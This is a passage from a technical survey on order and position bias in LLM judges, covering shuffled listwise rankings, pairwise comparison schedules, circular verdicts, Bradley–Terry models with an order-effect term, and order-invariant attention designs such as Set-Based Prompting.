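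Neither design makes the judge order-invariant. Six answers can form 120 different sets of rotations, and the initial order determines which set the judge sees. With the Latin square, the result can likewise depend on which answer gets the letter A. Assigning the letters at random for each question at least prevents one system from benefiting every time. Exact balance may matter less than it seems, since random orders did just as well in the rubric experiment. With only six prompts, though, a balanced design takes no more computation than random orders.

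In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffle the list several times, ask for a ranking each time and then find the ranking that disagrees least with all the others. They tested this method, called permutation self-consistency, on tasks with a known solution, such as sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, and on search results.

With 20 shuffles, GPT-4's score on the arithmetic task rose from 83.5 to 89.6, and the score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 34.7 to 52.9. The score is the Kendall correlation with the correct order times 100, so 100 means a perfect ranking and −100 a completely reversed one. On average, five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that 20 gave. Raising the sampling temperature to vary the output had little effect, which fits the rubric result that repeating the same order gains almost nothing.

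Tang and colleagues also prove that the combined ranking approaches the correct one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that every ranking gets at least some of the answers in the right order and places the rest at random. A judge that always prefers longer answers doesn't meet this condition, and shuffling won't correct that preference. Their tests didn't include judging answers from chat models, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

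### Combining several rankings

Suppose a judge ranks the answers X, Y and Z in five shuffled prompts. Three times it returns X-Y-Z and twice Y-Z-X. The simplest way to combine these rankings is to average the ranks:

| Answer | Ranks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

Y wins. Tang and colleagues' method instead picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. X-Y-Z disagrees with two of the five rankings on the order of X and Y, two on X and Z, and none on Y and Z, for a total of four. Y-X-Z has five disagreements, Y-Z-X has six, and the other three possible rankings have at least nine each, so X wins.

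The methods give different results because X drops to last place twice. The average counts a fall of two places more heavily than a fall of one, while the second method counts only which of two answers came out ahead more often. If X came last because the judge neglects the slot it was in, the second method's result is better. The average has an advantage when every answer has been in every slot equally often, because a slot effect that moves each answer by a fixed number of places then cancels out.

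Finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements is computationally hard for long lists, but for six answers a program can check all 720 possible rankings without asking the judge again. Tang and colleagues also tried reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each answer across the rankings. It achieved 93.5% of the improvement, so shuffling matters more than the exact formula.

### Round robin, sorting and knockout

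Pairwise judging requires choosing which answers to compare. A round robin compares every pair. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) uses this method and presents each pair to the model in both orders. For each pair, an answer gets one point if it wins both times and half a point if the two verdicts contradict each other. Its total points determine its rank.

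Sorting saves comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. Binary insertion sort compares each new answer with the one in the middle of the current ranking, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Six answers need at most 11 comparisons, or 22 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout needs only five comparisons, or 10 calls, but it finds only the winner.

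A single error can do more damage when a schedule makes fewer comparisons. Suppose A is the best of six answers, F is the worst, and the judge gets every pair right except A against D, where it picks whichever answer comes first.

In a round robin, A and D get half a point each from this pair. A finishes with 4.5 points, B with 4, C with 3 and D with 2.5, so the ranking is still correct. Even if the judge had seen the pair only once and picked D, A would have tied with B for first place.

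In a sort, the same pair can do much more harm. If A is the last answer to join the ranking B-C-D-E-F, it is compared with D first. The program must place A above or below D, and if it treats the contradictory verdict as a loss for A, it places A below. A then beats the answers there and finishes fourth, without being compared with B or C.

In a knockout, one loss eliminates an answer. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on a quarter of the pairs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on SAGE's hard set. If a coin toss settles these cases and the judge is otherwise always right, the best answer has an 87.5% chance of winning each round. Its chance of winning three rounds in a row is then 0.875³, or 67%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

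Schedules that skip comparisons can also bring back an order effect, even when judging each pair in both orders has removed it from every pair. Qin and colleagues demonstrated this by ranking 100 search results per query, starting once from the order of a keyword search and once from the reverse. One of their schedules works like a bubble sort, starting at the bottom of the list, comparing neighbours and swapping them if the lower one wins. The table shows how well the first ten results match human ratings of relevance (NDCG@10, with 100 as the maximum).

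| Method | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Bubble sort, ten passes | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Bubble sort, one pass | 57.6 | 26.0 |
| Listwise, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.8 | 32.8 |

The three pairwise methods used the same open model, FLAN-UL2, and asked about each pair in both orders. The losses in the second and third rows must therefore come from the schedule of comparisons. One pass can move a good result to the top but leaves most of the others where they were. The listwise method did worse partly because the program kept the original order whenever the model's reply was unusable, and unusable replies were common in 2023.

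A search engine's order contains useful information, so keeping some of it in the final ranking can help. The order of six answers in a file is usually arbitrary, so a sort or knockout should at least start from a random order.

### Larger groups and fixed references

Setwise prompting is a compromise between pairwise and listwise judging. As *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) describes it, each call gives the model a small group of documents, and a sorting algorithm determines the groups. In the original experiments, Zhuang and colleagues found that setwise prompting took fewer calls than pairwise ranking and produced results that were about as good or better.

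Correcting for order removes much of the reduction in calls from judging three answers at once. To find the best of six answers, the judge could pick the best of each group of three, then compare the two winners. This takes three calls, compared with five for a knockout between pairs. With three rotations for each group and both orders for the final, it takes eight calls, compared with ten for a knockout that uses both orders. Exact invariance requires trying all six orders of each group, which raises the total to 14 calls, more than the knockout takes.

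*Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the number of calls by comparing every document with the same reference. The candidate is always in slot A and the reference in slot B, and the probability of A determines the rank. Ranking six answers against a separate reference takes six calls. No two candidates share a prompt, so their order can't affect the result as long as the choice of reference doesn't depend on it.

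When every candidate is compared with the same reference, it helps to keep the slots fixed, because the ranking doesn't change if the first slot adds the same amount to every candidate's log-odds. But a judge that returns only a letter can only sort the answers into those that beat the reference and those that don't. The result also depends on the choice of reference, which becomes a problem when verdicts are circular.

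### Circular verdicts

Verdicts are non-transitive if a judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. An order effect alone can cause this. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.4 in log-odds, Y is better than Z by 0.3, and an answer gains 0.8 from being shown first. X beats Y if X comes first, and Y beats Z if Y comes first. But Z also beats X if Z comes first, because 0.8 is more than X's lead of 0.7. Averaging the log-odds over both orders of each pair restores the correct ranking.

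Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges' preferences are circular. They used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval and four groups of three models, and averaged each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of the verdicts on three answers were circular when the models clearly differed in quality, and 8.4% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every group. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular.

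Circular results are strongly linked to position bias. GPT-4-Turbo produced 180 of them over the four groups, and in 178, swapping the answers flipped the verdict on at least one of the three pairs. Circular results made up 8.5% of the cases with such a flip, but only 0.2% of those without one. Near-ties may explain part of this link, since they make both flips and circular results more likely. Stronger evidence is that the number of circular results rose from 180 to 248 when Xu and colleagues used only one randomly chosen order per pair.

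For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 705 to 638. Averaging both orders often left this judge with a preference close to 50%, so tiny differences decided the winner.

Results for newer judges are similar. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on six answers would have to change to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. About 3.75 of the 15 pairs had contradictory verdicts, and each of these needs at least one change, which leaves only about 0.3 changes for everything else. For GPT-5 Chat, 6.5 of the 6.7 changes are necessary for the same reason. These counts may hide some circles, because changing one verdict can both settle a contradictory pair and break a circle.

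The judge's criteria can also shift from one pair to the next. Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced contradictory verdicts by 16% and the number of necessary changes by 11%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a checklist helped slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but made circular verdicts more common, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

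A judge can be affected by the order of answers even if it shows no circular preferences. For example, if each pair is shown in list order, a judge that always picks the first answer reproduces the original list as a perfectly consistent ranking.

### A fixed baseline or a round robin

AlpacaEval compares each model with one baseline and ranks the models by their win rates. Each new model needs only one set of comparisons, but this method assumes that the choice of baseline doesn't matter. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models, using each in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% had the same rank in any given pair of rankings.

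These figures sound worse than they are, because a tiny change in win rate can change a model's rank. With Llama 3 70B as the baseline, GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% and GPT-4-Turbo 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4o again had 68%, but GPT-4-Turbo had 72%. After averaging both orders, the researchers found no three models whose overall win rates formed a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

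They then ran a round robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. When both methods corrected for answer length, this ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.863 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval. With 20 models, that is 4 more of the 190 pairs in the same order as in Chatbot Arena. Correcting for length had a much larger effect, raising AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.632 to 0.821.

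A full round robin of 20 models needs 190 pairings for every question, so Xu and colleagues also propose a schedule based on Swiss-system tournaments, which pair players of similar strength. After each round, a new model's estimated score determines its next opponent. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes 5 pairings instead of 20, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the round robin.

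### Choosing a format

For six answers of clearly different quality, pointwise scoring with averaged probabilities is usually enough. It is also the better choice for a small judge that compares poorly. When the answers are close and the judge is strong, the safest option is a round robin in both orders, which takes 30 calls. If that is too many, the judge can score all six answers and then compare only the best three in both orders, which takes 12 calls. Any answer that ties for third place should also go through, so that the original order doesn't decide which answers are compared.

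A single listwise prompt is suitable for a rough first selection. If the ranking matters, the prompt needs to be run with the answers in at least five or six different orders, which takes no less compute than pointwise scoring.

The table assumes a judge whose verdicts don't vary by chance and a tie rule that ignores the original order.

| Method | Calls for six answers | Same ranking for any original order? | Typical failure |
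|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 6 | yes | close answers tie |
| Pointwise scoring with three rubric orders | 18 | yes, if all answers get the same three | some ties remain |
| Comparison with one reference, fixed slots | 6 | yes, if the reference doesn't depend on the order | another reference gives another ranking |
| Scoring, then the best three in both orders | 12 | yes, if ties at the cut-off go through | scoring eliminates the best answer |
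| Round robin in both orders | 30 | yes | high cost |
| Binary insertion sort in both orders | up to 22 | only without ties and circles | one error moves an answer several places |
| Knockout in both orders | 10 | only without ties and circles | one error eliminates the best answer |
| One listwise prompt | 1 | no | the slot affects the rank |
| Listwise, six rotations | 6 | no | the same neighbours stay together |
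| Listwise, balanced Latin square | 6 | no | effects of the wider order remain |
| Listwise, random shuffles | 5 to 20 | only on average | another set of shuffles gives another ranking |
| Listwise, every order | 720 | yes | prohibitive cost |

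## Estimating the order effect inside the ranking model

Judging every pair in both orders cancels the order effect but takes a second call per pair. An evaluation that ranks systems can instead estimate the order effect from only the letters the judge returns as verdicts, then remove it from the scores. One verdict per question can be enough if the order varies in the right way.

### An extra term in Bradley–Terry

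The extended model adds the order effect b to the score difference in plain Bradley–Terry:

i comes first: log-odds(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + b

i comes second: log-odds(i beats j) = s_i − s_j − b

A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b the second. *DIAL*, a September 2026 framework for using several LLM judges to rank systems, credits the idea to Davidson and Beaver (1977). Sports statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage.

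GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT from 2023 show what the term does. Vicuna-13B's log-odds of winning were 0.05 from the first slot and −1.17 from the second. With two equations and two unknowns, the solution is simple:

score difference = (0.05 − 1.17)/2 = −0.56

b = (0.05 + 1.17)/2 = 0.61

With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B is therefore 0.56 weaker than ChatGPT, whichever order the benchmark used. The first of two equally good answers would win 65% of the time.

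### Fitting the scores and the order effect together

With more systems, there are more results than unknowns, and a logistic regression finds the values that best fit all the results. Each verdict becomes one row, with a 1 in the column for the system in the first slot, a −1 for the system in the second slot, and a 0 for all others. An extra column, which is always 1, represents the order effect.

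| First | Second | X | Y | Z | Order | Did the first slot win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Z | X | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Y | Z | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | yes |

The regression finds the scores and the value of b that make the recorded verdicts most probable. With these values, the predicted number of wins matches the recorded number for each system and for the first slot. If b is positive, a system that won its games from the second slot gets a higher score than one that won equally often against the same opponents from the first. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the analyst has to fix one score at zero or make all scores add up to zero. Any logistic regression software can fit the model, and Liu and colleagues cite a dedicated R package, BradleyTerry2.

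Here too, two verdicts on the same pair of answers are not independent evidence. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by their research ideas, therefore treats the pair as the statistical unit. *DIAL* keeps both verdicts in the regression but, when calculating margins of error, groups the verdicts that the same judge gave on the same two systems. Resampling whole questions and refitting the model, as in an audit, also accounts for this dependence.

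The fit breaks down if one system wins every comparison, because the score that makes this result most probable is infinite. Similarly, a judge that always writes A has an infinite b, and its verdicts contain no information about the scores. When one system wins almost every comparison, *What Proves You Wrong* reports ranks and treats the size of the scores as meaningless. It also fits plain Bradley–Terry only to pairs where the same answer won in both orders. This filter makes a breakdown more likely, because it removes many of the close results that would have kept the scores finite.

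### Why each judge needs its own order effect

Judges differ in both the direction and the size of their order effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted this kind of model to 15 judges that compared short factual answers. The estimates of b ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a weak judge. Between two equally good answers, DeepSeek-chat would pick the first one 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a b of +1.42, would pick it 81% of the time.

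A single b would fall between the two judges' separate values and would not fully correct either judge's order effect. If DeepSeek-chat saw system X first more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, X would lose points because of answer order alone.

*DIAL* gives each judge its own b and its own set of scores, since judges also disagree about quality. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a shared order effect plus a deviation for each judge. This helps when some judges have made few comparisons, because an analyst can pull uncertain deviations towards zero. The paper recommends such a model, rather than average win rates, as the minimum for evaluations based on comparisons.

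A ranking can be accurate even when b is large. In the study by Xu and colleagues, b was around 1 or higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, yet plain Bradley–Terry still found the five best of 30 answers every time. The judges had seen every pair in both orders, and the best answers were clearly better than the rest.

### Which comparisons reveal the order effect

The order effect b can be estimated only if no change in the scores would affect the predictions in the same way. Raising b by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged only if the score difference between the first and the second system falls by 1 in every comparison. If some set of scores achieves this, the verdicts fit both values of b equally well, and more verdicts of the same kind won't help determine which is correct.

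*DIAL* turns this into a test that needs no statistics. In a graph of the systems, two systems have a line between them for each order in which the judge has compared them. Going around a closed loop, each step from the first slot to the second adds 1, and each step from the second to the first subtracts 1. If the total is nonzero for at least one loop, and the graph connects all the systems, the verdicts determine both b and the scores. The test works because score differences cancel around a closed loop, so whatever remains must come from the order.

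| Comparisons | Total around the loop | Can b be estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y in both orders | 2 | yes |
| X before Y, Y before Z, Z before X | 3 | yes |
| X before Y, Y before Z, X before Z | 1 | yes, but less precisely |
| Every system first, one baseline second | no loop | no |
| Every system first, either of two baselines second | 0 | no |
| The same, plus one baseline before the other | 1 | yes |

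In the first row, the walk goes from X to Y through the comparison with X first and returns through the one with Y first. Both steps add 1. X and Y are systems, not individual answers, so X can come first on one question and second on the next. Choosing the order at random for each question is therefore enough, and no question needs a second call. If every answer has its own score, as in best-of-N selection, the loop has to exist among the answers to one question.

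A triangle of comparisons always lets us estimate the order effect b, because going around it adds or subtracts b three times, and three such terms can't cancel out. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.4, Y is better than Z by 0.3, and b is 0.8. With X shown before Y, Y before Z and X before Z, the log-odds that the judge picks the first answer are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.5. Without an order effect, the first two would add up to the third. Here they add up to 2.3, which exceeds the third by 0.8, the value of b.

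If all answers are of similar quality, a triangle in which each system comes first once estimates b as precisely as a pair judged in both orders with the same total number of verdicts. The arrangement in the example needs nine times as many verdicts for the same precision, because combining its three results gives b rather than 3b, with the same amount of noise.

Triangles also require score differences to add up, an assumption that isn't needed when the judge sees a pair in both orders. If a judge's criteria shift from one pair to the next, the resulting inconsistency may show up in the model as an order effect. Xu and colleagues mention only one way to identify b, which is to vary the order within a pair. This design is safer, though *DIAL* proves that it isn't necessary.

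### One baseline, always in the same slot

Many evaluations compare each new system with a single baseline. If the baseline always comes second, the order effect can't be separated from the baseline's strength. Suppose systems P, Q and R win 75%, 60% and 50% of their comparisons. Both explanations in the table predict exactly these win rates.

| | No order effect | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of P | 1.10 | 0.30 |
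| Score of Q | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| Score of R | 0 | −0.80 |
| Score of the baseline | 0 | 0 |

P is 0.69 ahead of Q in both columns. The three systems therefore keep their order and the distances between them, so fixed slots are acceptable when only the ranking of the candidates matters. But Q beats the baseline when there is no order effect and loses to it when there is one, so a developer can't use this design to find out whether a new model is better than the current one.

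Adding a second baseline, also in the second slot, doesn't help, because a walk from P to one baseline, on to Q, then to the other baseline and back to P gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Comparing the two baselines with each other would create a triangle. The simplest remedy is to reverse the order on some questions for at least one system. With R in the second slot, the win rate would be 50% under the values in the left column and 17% under those in the right. Because these predictions differ, the observed win rate can be used to estimate b and then correct the scores of P and Q as well, assuming b is the same for all three systems.

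### Why fitting plain Bradley–Terry to averages is wrong

Plain Bradley–Terry is misspecified when it is fitted to the average of each pair's probabilities from the two orders, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce the averages, however much data there is. Averaging shrinks the differences between systems, as the section on two-order judging showed, and it shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones. When b is 2, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.45 and a true difference of 2 becomes 1.05. The differences no longer add up, because two steps of 0.45 make only 0.90.

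*DIAL* proves that this happens whenever b isn't zero and the judge has compared three systems with one another, apart from exceptional coincidences. The winner of each pair still stays the same, and when b is small, the averages behave almost like scores on a compressed scale. For example, with a b of 0.8, two steps of 1 add up to 1.73 after averaging, while a direct comparison of the two systems at the ends gives 1.78.

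Averaging the two orders can change a ranking when systems have faced different opponents. Suppose the order effect b is 2, and P is better than M by 1, M is better than Z by 1, and Q is better than Z by 1.9. The judge has compared only these three pairs, each in both orders. P is 2 above Z, so it should rank ahead of Q. But after averaging, plain Bradley–Terry ranks Q first, putting it 0.98 above Z and P only 0.90 above. Fitting b along with the scores avoids this problem and, unlike averaging the log-odds of each pair, doesn't require probabilities from the judge.

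### Testing the model with few swapped pairs

*DIAL* collected 410,164 judgments from 21 LLM judges, 18 open and three commercial. The judges compared answers from three collections with human verdicts: Chatbot Arena with 20 systems, MT-Bench with six, and PandaLM with five. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. *DIAL* excluded a 22nd judge because it declared ties in more than half of its verdicts on every collection. The main analysis leaves out the remaining ties, between 7% and 11% of the verdicts, but counting them as half a win for each side led to the same conclusions.

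For the hardest test, the researchers took the five judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts on Chatbot Arena had changed most often with the order of the answers. For each pair of systems, they kept all the verdicts in which one particular system came first, but only 5% of the verdicts in the reverse order. They then measured how well the resulting scores predicted human verdicts not used in the fit.

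A plain Bradley–Terry model that pooled all judges and ignored order became much worse on this lopsided data. The models with an order effect for each judge remained stable on all three collections. They also handled eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. On Chatbot Arena, the estimates held up even without any of the swapped verdicts. Almost every pair of systems had still been compared in one order, so the triangles were enough to determine b.

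The ranking model can therefore correct for the order effect in old data collected without balancing the order, as long as the comparisons contain suitable loops. New evaluations don't need to rely on this, because choosing the order at random takes no extra work.

### Adding a few human comparisons

Removing the order effect gives the judges' own preferences, which may differ from people's. *DIAL* uses a small number of human comparisons to close this gap, in three steps:

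1. Fit scores and an order effect for each judge, and extract the ranking pattern that the judges have in common.
2. Assume that people's scores follow the same pattern, multiplied by an unknown number. Use the human comparisons to estimate this number.
3. Let the human comparisons also change the pattern itself if the two kinds of evidence disagree.

The second step uses human labels to estimate a single multiplier, which scales the distances between systems but can't reorder them unless it is negative. This step therefore needs few labels. With 20 systems, a ranking from human labels alone has to estimate 19 score differences instead of one multiplier. If people do share the judges' pattern, the expected prediction error of the human-only ranking is 19 times as large for the same number of labels.

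The third step protects against the case where they don't. The method minimises the sum of the error on the human verdicts and a weighted error on the LLM verdicts. With a weight of zero, the LLM verdicts have no effect, and with an infinite weight, the pattern from the first step stays unchanged. To choose the weight, the method estimates how well each candidate weight would predict a human comparison that wasn't used in the fit.

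On Chatbot Arena, a ranking from human labels alone required about 800 comparisons before the fit worked reliably. *DIAL* agreed well with the human ranking with fewer than that. With only 2,000 LLM judgments, the adaptive version improved as human labels were added, while the version with the fixed pattern hardly improved.

The common pattern doesn't fit every group of users. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected it for the 828 non-English questions in every usable split of the data. A pattern fitted to those questions alone passed the test and predicted the human ranking better.

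### Order can be separated from quality, but verbosity often can't

It is tempting to add further terms to the model, for example one for a judge's taste for long answers. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine such a term if every answer has its own score and a fixed length. Let x be 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, and let c be the number of points the judge awards for wordiness:

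log-odds(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + c × (x_i − x_j) + b, with i in the first slot

Raising the score of every wordy answer by 1 and lowering c by 1 changes none of the predictions. So when a wordy answer wins often, more comparisons can't show whether it is good or the judge just likes wordy answers. The effect of an answer's slot can be separated from its quality because the same answer can come first in one prompt and second in another, while its wordiness stays the same.

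The researchers checked the proof on 48 sets of answers that four open models had judged. They varied c by 1 in either direction, refitted everything else and recorded the change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the verdicts). A change of about 2 is normally enough to rule out a value at the 95% level. The change was 0.0000 in all 48 sets, even though the largest contained 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

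To make c measurable, they wrote a terse and a wordy version of each answer, with the same facts, and gave both versions one shared score. The change in log-likelihood was now 10.8 with eight pairs of versions and 172.7 with 40. Like swapping the order, this works because the feature varies while the quality stays the same.

Software often reports a value for c anyway. To get a unique solution, analysts usually add a prior, an initial assumption that pulls scores and coefficients towards zero. According to Xu and colleagues, this amounts to assuming that length and quality are unrelated. Where they had made that true by design, the correction raised the share of the best five of 30 answers that five biased judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, where people judged longer summaries to be better, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

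When nobody can write two versions of each answer, the researchers suggest checking the correction against a few trusted verdicts. The analyst applies it only if the corrected scores agree with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. In 6,000 trials with ten verdicts, no harmful correction passed this check, but only 34% of the useful ones did. With 40 verdicts, 59% of the useful ones passed.

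The proof doesn't cover every model with a length term. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* includes a length term in a ranking of systems, and its coefficient can be fitted because each system's answers vary in length from question to question. But a system's longer answers may also be its better ones, so the coefficient can still mix the judge's preference for length with quality. The order effect doesn't have this problem if the order is random.

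### When one constant isn't enough

The model assumes that coming first adds the same amount, b, to an answer's log-odds of winning in every pair. A constant b predicts more flips on near-ties, so finding them doesn't contradict the assumption. The assumption fails if the shift in log-odds changes with the task or the quality gap between the answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to be such a case. Its b was +0.05 in the study by Xu and colleagues but −4.7 in *BayesJudge*, although both prompts asked for a single letter. The two estimates for GPT-4o-mini were much closer, at −0.84 and −1.1. Xu and colleagues used lists of true and false statements and allowed no ties, while *BayesJudge* used news summaries and allowed ties. Either difference could explain the gap for Haiku 4.5, and an estimate of that model's b from one task would have been useless for correcting its judgments on the other.

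The order effect b can also vary with the quality gap between the answers. Suppose a judge picks the first slot on 20% of pairs regardless of content and decides by quality on the rest. If two answers are equally good, the first wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a b of 0.41. If one answer would win 98% of the time on quality alone, it wins 98.4% of the time from the first slot and 78.4% from the second, which corresponds to a b of 1.41. A single b fitted to both kinds of pairs would be too large for the close ones and too small for the lopsided ones.

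*DIAL* simulated an order effect that varied from pair to pair while its model still assumed a constant one. As the standard deviation of the effect rose from 0 to 1, the Kendall correlation between the adaptive version's ranking and the true one fell from 0.97 to 0.93. It remained higher than without an order term, and higher than the 0.89 for 800 human labels alone. This is encouraging, but the simulated variation was random. A judge that favours the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays could distort the ranking more if some systems mostly answered coding questions.

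A simple check is to group the verdicts by task and by fitted score difference, then compare the number of first-slot wins in each group with the number the model predicts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, each task can have its own b, provided the order of answers varies within every task. If the effect depends on the quality gap, judging in both orders is more reliable than adding complicated terms to the model.

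A b close to zero also doesn't prove that a judge ignores order, because flips in opposite directions cancel out, as they did for Perplexity Decider. Such flips would act as noise in the model and shrink the score differences.

### BayesJudge: a separate preference for each pair

*BayesJudge* also separates preference from order, but it doesn't rank systems. Each pair of answers has its own preference θ and its own tendency towards a tie, τ. Each judge has one order coefficient β. When answer X comes first, the probabilities of the three verdicts are proportional to

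X wins: e^(θ + β), tie: e^τ, Y wins: e^(−θ − β)

When X comes second, β changes sign. The log-odds of X against Y are therefore 2θ + 2β when X is first and 2θ − 2β when it is second, so β is half of b. With θ = 0.2, β = 0.4 and τ = 0, X wins 54% of the time when it is first, Y wins 16%, and 30% are ties. When X is second, it wins 27% of the time, Y wins 40%, and 33% are ties.

If the judge compares each pair in only one order, *BayesJudge* can't separate θ from β, because raising every θ and lowering β by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparing three answers with one another doesn't help, since no scores link the pairs. *BayesJudge* therefore queries the judge on every pair in both orders and saves no calls. The ranking model can work with one call per question because it reuses each system's score across many comparisons.

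Two single-letter verdicts give little information about one pair, so the program refines its estimate of β over many pairs. It keeps 300 candidate sets of judge coefficients. After each pair, it gives more weight to the candidates that explain the verdicts well, and it occasionally replaces the poor ones with variations of the good ones. It also estimates how often each human rater confuses a win, a loss and a tie. For each pair, it gives a probability for each of these three outcomes, which can show which pairs a human should recheck.

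In a simulation, the program correctly found almost no order effect in an unbiased judge, but it estimated a β of only 1.40 for a judge whose true β was 2.0. One likely reason is that its starting assumptions pull the preferences, and with them β, towards zero. On SummEval with GPT-4o-mini, including the order effect raised the average probability the program assigned to unseen verdicts by about 14%.

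*BayesJudge* is the better fit when individual verdicts matter, ties are common and several people have judged the same pairs. It shares the ranking model's main weakness, which is that each judge has a single constant for all pairs. It also assumes that the order doesn't affect τ, so a judge that declares ties more often when a particular answer comes first would distort the estimate.

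## Building a judge that cannot see the order

Asking in both orders and fitting an order effect both correct the verdicts of a judge that still reacts to order. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can instead change how it processes the prompt, so that every order of the answers leads to the same calculation.

### Why transformers react to order

Almost all LLMs are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that it refines layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted sum of information from other tokens, giving more relevant tokens a larger weight. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Transformers get word order from two other features.

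An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers because of the causal mask and the position encoding. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the tokens of the second answer take in information from the first answer, but not the other way round. The position encoding in most current models numbers the tokens from the start of the prompt and makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. The verdict comes after both answers, so it is closer to the second answer.

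*One Pass, Any Order* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, includes both influences in a formula for the score of candidate i:

score of i = f(context, candidate i, the candidates before i, position of i)

An order-invariant judge cannot use the last two inputs. The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, so they give the same result wherever the token is.

Removing only the causal mask or only the position encoding isn't enough. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that a model can reconstruct the order of a text from the causal mask alone. The two may also have opposite effects. In experiments reported in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the mask tended to favour distant text and the most common position encoding nearby text. The balance between them may be one reason why judges favour different slots.

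The letters in front of the answers matter too. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of letter and position separately in two open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, which chose among up to 20 options. Giving the options new letters without moving them changed 9% of Gemma's choices and 14% of Qwen's. Moving the options while each kept its letter changed 12% and 23%.

### Giving all answers the same positions

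The first of these designs, Set-Based Prompting, changes the mask and the position numbers of an existing model. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. The model reads the question as usual.
2. Every answer starts at the same position number, directly after the question.
3. An answer's tokens attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same answer, but never to another answer.
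4. The text after the answers continues from the end of the longest one and attends to everything before it.

This design keeps the word order within each answer, but the calculation doesn't depend on which answer came first. Suppose the question has 10 tokens (positions 0 to 9), answer X has 4, answer Y has 6, and a closing instruction has 3. The table compares the ordinary prompt with this design and the later ones.

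| Design | Positions of X | Positions of Y | Closing instruction | Attention between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, X first | 10–13 | 14–19 | 20–22 | Y attends to X |
| Ordinary prompt, Y first | 16–19 | 10–15 | 20–22 | X attends to Y |
| Set-Based Prompting | 10–13 | 10–15 | 16–18 | none |
| Set-LLM | 10–13 | 10–15 | 20–22 | only through the rest of the prompt |
| PINE and RoToR | 16–19 while X's tokens attend to Y | 14–19 while Y's tokens attend to X | 20–22 | in both directions |
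| Prism-1 | 10–13 | 10–15 | none | none |

Set-Based Prompting needs no training and uses slightly less computation than an ordinary prompt, because it skips the attention between answers. It lowers accuracy, since the model never learned to read several texts at the same position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, not on judging. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, they compared it with ordinary prompts that listed the options in two orders. For every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell between the share of questions the ordinary model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one, which is a wide range. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, Llama 3 did about as badly with Set-Based Prompting as it did with ordinary prompts in the worst of all 24 orders.

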